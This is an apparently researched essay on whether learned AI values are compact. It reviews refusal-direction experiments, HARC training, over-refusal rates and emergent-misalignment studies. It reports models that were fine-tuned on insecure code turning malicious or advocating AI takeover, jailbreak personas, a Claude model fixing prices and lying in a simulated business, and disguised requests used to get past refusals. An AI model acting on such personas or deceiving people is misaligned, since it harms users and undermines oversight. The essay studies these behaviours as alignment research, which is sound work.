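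In Llama-3.1-8B the swap test gave a different result. Moral directions accounted for 85 percent of the effect on refusal and 79 percent of the effect on judgment, while the harmfulness direction alone accounted for 59 percent of the effect on refusal. Llama's refusals appear to draw on broad moral content, which fits its loss of judgment when the refusal direction was removed. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference. The Llama figures come from layer 12, where OLMo's figures were 43 percent for refusal and 53 percent for judgment, a much narrower gap than at layer 16. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in this Llama model are most alike around layer 12 and separate in later layers.

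Results from the other two models are inconclusive. Qwen2.5-7B used more than the harmfulness direction, but 19 pairs were too few to show how much more. The evidence from GPT-OSS-20B is only correlational. While the model reasons, its refusal direction has a cosine similarity of 0.49 with harm and 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace. The claim that refusal bypasses moral knowledge therefore has causal evidence from one model and a counterexample in another.

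### Consequences for compact values and the approval proxy

These results weaken the most direct argument for the compact-values reading, which treats the refusal direction as a short pointer to what the model knows about right and wrong. In OLMo the direction barely overlaps with the moral subspace, and a model without it still judges moral questions as well as before. The reading could still be right, because it does not depend on the refusal direction in particular. Evidence that moral knowledge forms in pretraining and outlasts post-training supports it. The harmfulness direction is also a better candidate for the pointer because, at least in some models, it affects what the model judges and not just what it says. However, this direction represents whether a request is harmful, which is not enough to identify good outcomes.

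OLMo gives more support to the approval-proxy reading. If human raters reward a model for refusing certain requests, the easiest thing for it to learn is a cue for when to refuse, which need not involve most of what the model has learned about morality. We would then expect a refusal direction like OLMo's, which post-training builds almost from scratch and which makes little use of the moral subspace. This support is indirect, because none of these studies measured approval, and a cue for harm is different from a cue for what raters like. Llama counts against the reading because its refusal direction uses most of the available moral content, so it is not a very rough proxy. Even in OLMo, a crude rule for refusing could exist alongside a much better basis for the model's other choices.

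A third possibility is that the direction selects a character for the model to play. One small check in OLMo did not support this. Ablating a direction for the assistant's voice changed only one of 100 decisions about harmful requests.

### Training the two directions together

If a model can recognize harm and still fail to refuse, one remedy is to link recognition to refusal. HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), a training method from Chua and colleagues, aims to do this by adjusting a small set of added weights so that harmful prompts produce high readings on both the harmfulness and refusal directions, and harmless prompts produce high readings on neither.

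Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the activation at the last instruction token, and p_ref the similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last template token. For a harmful prompt, the training penalty is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where m is a target level. If m were 0.5, similarities of 0.6 and 0.1 would give a penalty of 0 + 0.4, and training would push the second similarity up. For a harmless prompt the penalty is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which pushes both down to zero. Nothing in the formula ties one direction to the other. They come to move together because the same prompts raise or lower both, and after training their cosine similarity was much higher in the layers that HARC had targeted.

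HARC applies the same penalties to the first 32 tokens of the response, because Chua and colleagues found that a model often registers harm while writing a harmful answer even if it missed the harm in the prompt. Two other terms train the model to refuse harmful prompts and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original. The results below compare HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The harmful requests in the test were disguised to get past refusal.

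| Model and training | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests | Average capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 0.647 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 0.714 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 0.717 |

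Ordinary fine-tuning made the models more cautious about everything, while HARC made them refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. On a second test of over-refusal, however, Llama did slightly worse than before, at 8.1 percent against 7.4. The method also worked on models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. These results are fairly good evidence that the models already contained a usable representation of harm, and that relatively little training could connect it to their behavior. That favors the compact-values reading, at least for harm.

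The connection is easy to break, since someone with access to the weights can undo HARC with about 160 harmful examples. HARC also strengthens only the recognition that a model already has, so it did least for requests that the model did not register as harmful. Reblitz-Richardson proposes going further by training refusal to depend on the rest of the moral subspace, as moral judgment already does. It is not yet known whether that would make refusal harder to remove.

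## Whether the controlling direction selects a character

Some directions control a much wider range of behavior than refusal. Adding one to an ordinary chatbot can make it express contempt for women, recommend crimes or argue that AI should take over, even when the question didn't call for any of this. This suggests a third reading of single-direction control, in which the direction encodes no value and only selects the character the model plays.

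*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out the idea behind this reading. To predict text well, a model must predict what many kinds of people would write next, so pretraining teaches it to simulate many characters, or personas. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly talk to that character. A novelist can decide to replace an honest doctor with a con man, and that one decision changes every later line of dialogue because the novelist already knows how con men talk. If a direction works like that decision, we can't infer from its simplicity how complicated either character is.

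For refusal, the small check in OLMo gave no support to this reading. The evidence about broad misconduct is more favorable.

### Emergent misalignment and its direction

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues retrained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant inserting security flaws into code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. About 20 percent of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6 percent of its answers to a wider set of 48. When the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the broad misconduct largely disappeared. The misconduct therefore seems to come from what the code implies about the person writing it.

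Most later studies score misconduct the same way. A second model rates each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence.

A loss of refusal training does not explain the effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Training it on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

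Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, looked for a direction behind this behavior in Qwen2.5-14B. They retrained the model on bad medical advice until 18.8 percent of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They found a direction for each of the 48 layers in the usual way, by subtracting the average for aligned answers from the average for misaligned ones. They then added a direction to the normal chat model, one layer at a time. Doing this at layers 12 to 31 produced misaligned answers, at rates of up to 50 percent in the middle layers.

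For ablation they took the direction from a second model, which they had retrained on the same medical data with far fewer added weights.

| Model retrained on | Direction ablated | Misaligned answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | Its own, a separate one at each layer | 11.25% → 0% |
| Bad medical advice | Its own from layer 24, at every layer | 11.25% → 1% |
| Reckless advice on extreme sports | The medical model's from layer 24, at every layer | 20.2% → 4.5% |

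The last row is the most informative because the direction came from a model with different training data. The two models must have learned something in common.

However, they did not have to learn it in the same form. Soligo and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with a minimal kind of retraining that learns one fixed vector, in effect a steering vector, and can only add multiples of it to the activations at one layer. This vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the direction computed from averages at the same layer, so the two are nearly perpendicular.

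One explanation is that both vectors contain a common direction, mixed with much that is irrelevant. Two unit vectors that each have a component of 0.2 along a common direction, and nothing else in common, would have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.04. In support of this, ablating the averaged direction from the trained vector reduced misalignment by 30 percent, although the part removed was only 4 percent as long as the vector. Ablating the same direction from the model's activations at that layer reduced misalignment by 76 percent. The other explanation is that later layers turn different changes in activations into similar ones. The changes that the two vectors caused in later layers had a cosine similarity of 0.42. Both explanations may be partly right. On either one, as with refusal, successful steering does not show that the model itself stores anything along that direction.

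### Why training favors general misconduct

A model retrained on bad medical advice could have learned to give bad medical advice and nothing else. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that this narrow solution exists and has its own direction. They obtained it by penalizing departures from the original model's output probabilities. They concluded that the general solution is more efficient and more stable than the narrow one.

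"Efficient" refers to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a single token the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token in the training example, so the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22 as p rises from 0.5 to 0.8. General misalignment achieved a lower loss than the narrow solution, which means it made the bad medical advice more probable. It was also more "stable", meaning that it held up better when researchers disturbed the solution after training. The general direction also had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text.

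These measures describe what is easy for a pretrained model to learn and do not show that malice is simple in itself. If pretraining has supplied a reckless or malicious character, switching to it immediately makes bad medical advice more probable, while being malicious only about medicine requires learning an exception for every other subject. A scale from good to bad learned in pretraining would provide the same shortcut, so the result does not favor characters over scales.

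In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) give the efficiency claim some support. They varied the training schedule to look for other solutions and found no strong run that kept better broad alignment at a similar or lower loss.

But the advantage of the general solution depends on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, retrained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. When they trained a small set of added weights, 3.4 percent of answers to general questions were misaligned. When they trained all the weights on the same data, only 0.3 percent were, and the activations moved slightly away from the misalignment direction. They suggest that broad misconduct is a shortcut that is unnecessary when enough weights can be adjusted. Bad medical advice still produced broad misconduct when they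 trained all the weights, so the number of adjustable weights is only part of the explanation.

### Directions that fail to transfer

The sports and medical models of 2025 were both trained on bad advice in plain English. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the direction carries over to models with less similar training data. They compared the directions from several retrained versions of OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, and in some cases rewrote the data as code while keeping its content.

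| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity of the directions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| OLMo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
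| Qwen | Bad medical advice and aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

Directions from advice and conversation datasets resemble one another, even when one dataset is harmful and the other is only about liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Directions from code datasets differ from them. Format seems to explain much of the agreement that Soligo and colleagues found.

Li and colleagues also tried to repair one model with another's direction. OLMo retrained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Ablating its own direction reduced this to 1.30 percent, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28 percent. Ablation can make behavior worse if the component it removes had been suppressing misconduct. Whatever the cause, a direction that represented evil in every version of the model would not have this effect. The comparison covers only one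 model at one layer, and the 2025 transfer result remains good evidence for models that learned from similar data.

Li and colleagues also argue that models with emergent misalignment have not adopted a generally evil persona. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of several hundred user prompts lay from the harmful training data. The retrained model's answers tended to be more evil for prompts closer to that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They then compared four models retrained on insecure code with the same models instructed to act evil. On a broader set of prompts, the average correlation was −0.75 after retraining and −0.08 under the instruction.

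The correlations behind the second average, measured under the instruction, ranged from −0.66 in OLMo to 0.69 in Gemma. In OLMo, the correlation was about the same under the instruction as after retraining. The result is evidence against a switch that puts the model into one evil role everywhere, but it is compatible with a character that appears more readily the more a conversation resembles the one in which the model learned it.

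### Evidence for characters

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found features that look like characters. They compared GPT-4o before and after retraining on bad advice, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment under steering. In pretraining documents, the strongest of these activates mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also activates when users try to get around a chatbot's rules by giving the chatbot a persona. Steering toward this feature makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, so the researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine activate on sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice.

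After Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers, its written reasoning also sometimes named a persona it was playing, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". Anthropic's *Persona vectors* reports that directions for traits such as evil become active before the response begins and predict which persona will appear. We would expect this if the model selects a character before writing its response, but we could see the same timing if the direction represented how bad the answer would be.

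If such features come from characters in the training text, researchers should be able to find the texts. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for them using four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. One feature in Gemma 3 responds to attempts to put a chatbot into an "evil" mode, and steering along it made 62 percent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after retraining on harmful advice. The researchers ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated 23 such features. Villains, domination and coercive control recurred among the top documents, and the link with villains was clearest for the Gemma 3 feature. Features for sarcasm responded to mockery on almost any subject.

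The tracing is correlational, since a document can activate a feature without having helped to create it. The models' real training data is also secret, so the million documents are only a substitute for it. As a more direct test, Vetter and colleagues retrained models on the documents they had found. Human-written text did not produce coherent misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58 percent, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32 percent of the time. When another language model turned the same material into questions and answers, the rate in Gemma 3 reached 10.42 percent with few incoherent answers, while questions and answers based on random documents gave 3.96 percent. The villainous content therefore contributed to coherent misalignment, but only when it was written as an assistant's answers. Vetter and colleagues suggest that such training may attach an existing persona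 to the assistant role, which would explain why training on text about villains was not enough.

A feature that responds to villains' speech might represent what they say rather than who they are. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, controlled for this by keeping the words fixed. Qwen2.5-14B processed each response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious, so any difference in activations had to come from how the speaker was described. The main directions of difference overlapped heavily across four subjects, with a score of 0.51 compared with an expected 0.0008 for random sets of directions. Most of what they shared was also distinct from writing style.

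Nadaf fixed these directions before any harmful training took place, then intervened on them:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful training, no ablation | 27.7% |
| Harmful training with the persona directions ablated throughout | 0.0% |
| Harmful training with random directions ablated throughout | 27.5% |
| No harmful training, persona directions added at increasing strength | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |

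This is the strongest evidence that emergent misalignment works through something the model already represents about the speaker. When the directions were ablated only after harmful training, misalignment fell by about a third, so misconduct the model has already learned may not depend on them alone.

Ablating the persona directions also kept the model from learning the bad advice in its training data. In a related experiment, Nadaf prevented training from changing the weights along certain shared directions. Misalignment fell somewhat, and so did the model's ability to portray a capable villain on request. Under the character reading, we would expect both to fall if the model uses the same mechanism to portray a villain and to behave like one. But Nadaf acknowledges that the ablation may have removed the model's ability to represent any character, and every measurement comes from one model.

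### A villain switch or a good-evil scale

Nadaf's two speakers differ both in who they are and in how good they are. The directions could therefore select a reckless character or represent the speaker's position on a general scale from good to evil. Either would explain why steering produces broad misconduct, so we need other evidence to tell which is correct.

If the direction were a single scale, every way of moving a model to the bad end should produce much the same misconduct. If it selected a character, the misconduct should vary with the character. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while a feature for satire did produce factual errors. Models retrained on different data also had different mixtures of faults, and none of the mixtures matched the effect of a single feature. The three strongest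 features that Vetter and colleagues found in Gemma 2 produced different answers to the same question: fantasies of being worshipped by the whole world, rules for how men and women should behave, and a call for a mass movement. These differences suggest several bad characters rather than a single scale.

However, the characters have something in common. Soligo and colleagues built separate directions for sexist, medical and financial misconduct, and each had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general direction. The sexist direction made every misaligned answer sexist, but they caution that it may be the general direction combined with the topic of gender. A scale of badness would give the directions a shared component, but the component could also be a general villain type, like the traits shared by villains in different novels.

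The gradual rise in Nadaf's last row could mean that every answer gets steadily worse, or that a switch flips in 20 percent of answers and then in 45 percent. The scoring can't distinguish the two because it counts each answer only as misaligned or not. Distinguishing them would require checking whether intermediate steering produces mildly bad answers or a mixture of good and villainous ones.

A more direct test would be to ask the steered model about other people's conduct. If the direction represents a scale of good and evil, it should apply to anyone, so steering along it might change whether the model classes a stranger's theft as wrong. If the direction makes the model play a villain, that answer could stay the same, because a well-written villain knows which acts are wrong. The test would need neutral answers such as "A" and "B", and it would have to allow for villains who lie.

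Retraining also seems to do more than replace one character with another. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a moral questionnaire in the roles of 100 different people. If retraining only switched the Assistant's character, those other roles should stay intact. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the rating scale rose from 19 percent to 73 percent after training on insecure code, and to 48 percent after secure code. Repeated answers in the same role also became less consistent. All the characters became cruder, which we would not expect from either a switch or a scale.

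The evidence so far favors several bad characters that share a component over a single universal one. It is still unclear whether that component is a scale of good and evil.

### Whether a character or a scale amounts to values

Marks and colleagues attribute preferences to the Assistant as a reader attributes them to a character in a story, and are more hesitant to attribute them to the model that writes the character. A character the model plays can still affect the world. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business with the goal of maximizing profit, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. If valuing an outcome means bringing it about when one has the choice, a character can have values in a practical sense. But those values are contained in everything the model has learned about how such a character would act, not in the direction that selects the character. That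 knowledge may be as complicated as Yudkowsky thinks human values are.

A scale is closer to a value because it ranks things, but these experiments measure how a chatbot talks to users, and a ranking of remarks may not extend to a ranking of possible futures. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts emergent misalignment as minor good news, since it suggests that training an AI to behave well in one respect may improve it in others. Optimists draw a much stronger conclusion from the same finding. The book's site expresses doubt that the direction represents real goodness, and suggests that it might, for example, give too much weight to social consensus. It adds that an AI can have a concept of goodness without being moved by it, and that the important question is what determines which mask the AI wears.

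Marks and colleagues regard that question as open and describe two extreme answers. In the first, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own, so making the AI safe means giving the Assistant good intentions. In the second, the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. Steering toward a villain would change what users read in either case, so the experiments cannot show which answer is right. If a model behaved in a way that no plausible character would, that would be evidence of something beyond the characters. Marks and colleagues consider some possible examples, such as a capable model stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, but think they more likely come from a model trying and failing to play its part.

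## What "simple" can mean when one direction controls behavior

"Simple" can mean that human values have a short description, that a model which already knows a lot about people needs little extra information to pick out those values, or that a researcher needs few directions to switch a behavior on or off. The refusal experiments measured only the number of directions, so they don't show that what a controlling direction represents, whether values, approval or a character, is simple in either of the first two senses.

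### Description length, pointer size and control dimension

Let V be a function that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes people would prefer if they had thought everything through. K(V) is the Kolmogorov complexity of V, the length of the shortest program that computes it from scratch. The size of the pointer is K(V|M), the length of the shortest program that computes V with the help of a trained model M, not counting the size of M itself.

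The text of a long novel takes up about a megabyte, but a reader whose library has the novel can find it using only its title, which takes perhaps 20 bytes. The title is enough because the library already contains the full text, which is as complex as before.

Two inequalities connect these quantities, where c is a small constant:

K(V|M) ≤ K(V) + c

K(V) ≤ K(M) + K(V|M) + c

The pointer can't be much longer than the shortest full description of the values, because a program can ignore the model and use that description instead. The full description can't be much longer than the model and pointer together, because writing out both also describes the values from scratch. So if human values are complex and the pointer to them is short, training must have put the complexity into the model.

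The control dimension counts directions rather than measuring description length, so it can be large for a very simple rule. Suppose a model gives each of ten banned words its own direction and refuses if any of the ten readings is above 5. The list of words fits in 100 bytes, but a researcher would have to ablate all ten directions to stop these refusals. (Subtracting a large amount of all ten at once would also work, and that counts as steering along a single direction, so the control dimension depends partly on how one intervenes.) The opposite case, a low control dimension with a very long description, matters more for the fragility-of-value argument.

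### Why complex values could also produce one direction

Economists and philosophers represent an agent's preferences with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. The function may take account of life, health, friendship, novelty and many other things, with exceptions for each, but it still outputs one number per outcome. Otherwise it would leave some pairs of outcomes unranked.

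If a model with complex values computes a single number from them, and later layers use that number to choose words, the number could easily be represented along one direction. Changing the value along that direction would then change the behavior. The same could happen with a crude utility function, which also outputs one number. A single controlling direction is therefore about as likely if the model's values are complex as if they are crude, so finding one gives little reason to prefer either hypothesis.

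Most language models score each possible next token by multiplying the final activation entry by entry with a vector for that token and adding up the products, which is the same calculation as a reading. If a model can start its response with "Sorry" to refuse or "Sure" to comply, the gap between the two scores is proportional to a reading along one direction, the difference between the two tokens' vectors. Any such model therefore has a direction at the last layer that controls the choice between these two words, whether its reasons for choosing are good or bad.

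Imagine two models that refuse whenever the reading of their refusal direction is above 5. The careful model computes that reading from who might get hurt, how badly, whether they agreed to it, and much else. The keyword model computes it by checking for words from a short list.

| Request | Careful model's reading | Keyword model's reading |
|---|---|---|
| How to build a pipe bomb | 9 | 8 |
| How to make a bath bomb | 1 | 8 |
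| How to talk a confused widow into changing her will | 8 | 0 |
| How to boil an egg | 0 | 0 |

Ablating the direction sets every reading to zero, and both models answer all four requests. Adding 10 makes both models refuse all four. The models respond identically, although one's rule fits on a page and the other's may need gigabytes. Weaker steering would reveal a difference on the bath bomb, but only because the models already treat that request differently without steering. To distinguish the models, a researcher could try unusual requests without steering, or examine what feeds the direction, as Reblitz-Richardson did in OLMo with a swap test.

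The one-number argument assumes that a model combines its considerations before the layer where researchers intervene. People may not always do this, since someone can feel torn between loyalty and fairness without reaching a total. A model could likewise keep its considerations separate until the last few layers, and then there might be no single middle-layer direction that controls the outcome. For harmful requests, the refusal experiments are evidence against this in the models where a middle-layer direction controls refusal. They suggest that the considerations had merged by that point, but they don't show how many there were.

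It is easy to make a similar mistake about people. In the article on complexity of value, Yudkowsky warns that goodness feels like a simple property, so people underestimate how complicated the boundary is between high-value and low-value outcomes. Someone can tell immediately that one holiday was better than another without being able to write down the rule behind that judgment.

### The size of a direction and the size of a network

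A direction with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each takes up 8 KB. A network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 14 GB, about 1.7 million times as much. The direction's meaning depends on the network, because the same numbers would normally pick out nothing of interest in an unrelated model.

Keeping only the sign of each entry would reduce the 8 KB to 512 bytes, and if the entries follow a bell curve, the result would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original direction. If we also treat Gemma's sparse autoencoder dictionary as given, 14 bits are enough to name one of its 16,384 features. The size of a pointer therefore depends heavily on what we assume the reader already has. But 8 KB is not obviously small, since Yudkowsky allowed only 1,000 bytes in his illustration for a complete specification of a worthwhile life.

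Let F be the function computed by reading the direction. Writing out the direction takes about 8 KB, so K(F|M) is at most about 8 KB. The same bound would apply to K(V|M), the complexity of a pointer to human values, only if F ranked outcomes as V does, and we have no reason to expect that of the refusal direction.

Even if F and V were the same, 14 GB would be only an upper bound on the complexity of human values. The network also contains French grammar, organic chemistry and Python, most of which has nothing to do with values. Engineers can often store its weights in 4 bits each with little loss of performance, which reduces 14 GB to 3.5 GB. A different program might compute the same function in far less space, and no general procedure can find the shortest one. The 14 GB is therefore not evidence that values are complex, since the keyword model could also occupy 14 GB.

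The human genome suggests a lower ceiling. It has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or about 775 MB. Yudkowsky traces human values to drives that natural selection built, and whatever people inherit of those drives must fit in the genome. A 7-billion-parameter network with 16-bit weights is about 18 times as large. Someone with Yudkowsky's view should not be surprised that such a network has room for human values, and if it represented them accurately, that would be weak evidence that they are simpler than he supposed. An accurate representation in a network with fewer than about 390 million of these weights would be more surprising, because that network would be smaller than the genome.

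This comparison is a useful reply to anyone who thinks the abilities of large models refute the complexity thesis, but it does not set an upper limit on the complexity of adult values. People also get their values from language, upbringing and culture, which are not in the genome. The comparison is also irrelevant to the pointer, because a network can have the capacity to represent something without making it easy to find.

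A genome is also a description that nobody could use directly, since it takes a body and years of experience to turn it into a person with opinions. Yudkowsky considers an extreme case in which a Turing machine, an idealized computer, might need only 100 states to find human values by replaying evolutionary histories until a species like ours turned up. Its description would be tiny, but running it would take an impossible amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. He excludes such cases by limiting the thesis to methods that AI developers could realistically and acceptably use. The K(V) that matters for his thesis is therefore the length of the shortest description that somebody could find and run, which may be much longer than the shortest one that exists.

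### Ten values and two components

Psychologists often summarize human values in a few numbers, which might make them seem simple. Shalom Schwartz's theory has ten basic values: achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism. It arranges them in a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting values such as benevolence and achievement on opposite sides. People answer Schwartz's questionnaires by rating, on a six-point scale, how much each person described is like them.

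Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for the same ten values in Qwen2.5-7B in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*. They used 26,334 questions that people had asked chatbots, and a second model judged whether each response expressed a given value. They subtracted average activations to get two directions for each value, one from the model's ordinary responses and one from responses it wrote when instructed to prioritize that value. Steering along the ordinary directions raised the model's questionnaire scores for the target value by an average of 1.86 points in English, compared with 2.44 for the instructed directions.

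Han and colleagues then extracted what each pair of directions had in common and applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. Two components accounted for 72.5 percent of the variance among the ten shared directions. For ten unrelated directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional space, the figure would be only about 22 percent, so the regularity is real. The values also formed clusters that matched Schwartz's broader groupings fairly well.

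But the two components describe how ten averages differ from each other. Each average covers many responses, and averaging removes most of the differences among them, including how the model applied a value to a particular situation. Similarly, two components might capture most of the differences between the average word frequencies of ten genres of fiction. They might help a librarian sort books by genre, but they wouldn't contain enough information to write a detective story.

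The ten scores on a human questionnaire have a similar limitation. They show which values a person ranks above others, but the reader must already know what those values are. We cannot tell from a high benevolence score whether it is kinder to give a friend honest criticism or to keep quiet. In the notation above, ten numbers may describe a person's priorities well given everything the reader knows about people, but a description from scratch would also have to include that knowledge.

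The 27.5 percent of variance that the two components leave out could also matter, because variance measures how far apart directions are, not how much people would mind losing a value. Schwartz's "stimulation" covers excitement and novelty, which is close to what the mind in Yudkowsky's boredom example lacks. Stimulation has its own score among the ten values, but in a two-number summary its absence could look much like a modest change in several neighboring values.

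### Complexity relative to the AI's concepts

How long a description must be depends on which concepts its reader already has. *Occam's Razor, Complexity of Verbal Descriptions, and Core Concepts* makes this point about ordinary language, where people express new ideas in terms of familiar ones.

The choice of language usually makes little difference to Kolmogorov complexity. An interpreter lets a program written in one general-purpose language run in another, so switching languages changes the complexity by at most the interpreter's length. A trained network is an unusual language because its interpreter is the network itself, which may take up 14 GB. A concept could therefore have a very long description in Python but a very short one in the network's own concepts. In the extreme case, a language with a one-letter word for human values would make them about as simple as anything can be.

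In the comments on Nate Soares's 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares and another commenter debated which language should count. The commenter argued that fine-tuned language models had put the complexity thesis in doubt. These models learn a great deal about human concepts from text before anyone trains them to behave well, so they are less likely to misunderstand the later training.

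Soares agreed that "algorithmic complexity" was a misleading phrase in this context. He wrote that the important question is whether the correct concept of value is simple relative to the concepts the AI forms from everything it has observed. Value could be complex in an ordinary programming language but simple in terms of the AI's concepts, and then its complexity might not be much of an obstacle. Soares would then say that value was complex but that this turned out not to matter much, though he did not object to others calling value simple.

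But he did not expect this, and thought language models gave little evidence yet about whether their concepts were compact or correct. He compared them to monkeys, which are fairly good at passing on their genes but have no concept of genetic fitness that anyone could make them pursue. The commenter replied that monkeys lack the concept because they can't reason about genes, whereas a model that understands human text must understand human concepts, since these are just the meanings of the words.

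The commenter's argument is the stronger one for ordinary concepts. HARC's results suggest that models have a usable representation of harm, and monkeys have nothing comparable for fitness. But V stands for idealized preferences, and using the word "good" as people do is not enough to identify those. The pointer to the everyday concept may be short even if the pointer to V is long or the model has not learned V at all.

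Commenters had a related argument under Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), which holds that GPT-4 had made human values easier to specify. One suggested that a pointer to roughly human values could now be very short, since a program need only call GPT and ask what is good. Another objected that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is just as short and does not solve any part of the alignment problem. A third thought the analogy unfair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model built into the AI could share everything it knows. That is a good reason to expect better answers from the model than from the stranger, but neither that nor the pointer's length explains why the AI would act on those answers.

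The complexity thesis is about K(V), the length of the shortest program that specifies human values, with Yudkowsky's added limit on computing. For training an AI, K(V|M), the length of the shortest such program when the model M is already available, matters more because developers do not start from scratch. A low control dimension does not show that either quantity is small.

Soares gives a reason to think a short pointer could still be hard to get right. An AI that learns what people value will probably also learn similar concepts, such as what people think they want, or what their actual choices reveal about them, including their moral failings. Singling out one of 1,024 such concepts would take only 10 bits, which ten yes-or-no examples could in principle provide if each ruled out half of the remaining concepts. Examples on which all the concepts agree provide no information, however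 many there are.

Training may also favor some of these concepts over others. Another commenter on Barnett's post said the relevant quantity is the complexity of the objective "conditional on the world model", and asked which goal is the simplest that performs well in training. On this view, a short pointer to human values is not enough if an even shorter pointer to something else fits the training data equally well. Suppose training favors simple goals in proportion to 2^(−k), where k is the length of the pointer in bits. If the pointer to human values took 14 bits and the pointer to what raters approve of took 10, training would be 2^4, or 16, times as likely to produce the goal of getting raters' approval, unless the data included cases where the two goals conflict.

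## The case that learned values are compact and easy to target

The compact-values reading accepts that human values are complex, and holds that pretraining has already dealt with most of the complexity. As an argument it has four premises:

1. Pretraining gives a language model a good grasp of human moral concepts.
2. A small pointer picks that grasp out from everything else the model has learned.
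3. Training can set the pointer, so that the model acts on those concepts.
4. Once set, the pointer governs the model's conduct broadly, including in situations unlike the ones in training.

If all four are true, learned values are compact and developers have the means to target them. The fragility-of-value argument would then matter much less in practice, because nobody would have to write a complete description of human values and risk leaving part of it out.

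### What models know about values

There is good evidence that models have the concepts of everyday morality. In OLMo-3-7B, a moral subspace formed early in pretraining, long before anyone trained the model to behave well. Anthropic relies on the same idea in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character it wants its Claude models to have. The document uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, given how much human text it was trained on.

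In his 2023 post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that models could already do something more useful than grasp these concepts. The post is about the value identification problem, which is to specify a function that tells valuable outcomes from worthless ones. Barnett distinguishes solving this problem from understanding values and from caring about them. In Yudkowsky's story of the burning building, an AI that only understood the user's values could predict that the user would hate to see their mother thrown into the sky, but might lie about it or keep quiet. An AI that solved the identification problem would rate each possible rescue openly and accurately when asked, and an AI that cared would try to get her out alive.

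Barnett claims that GPT-4 was well on the way to solving the identification problem. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant, even when that differed from what they literally said. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as a "human value function" about as good as an ordinary person's judgment.

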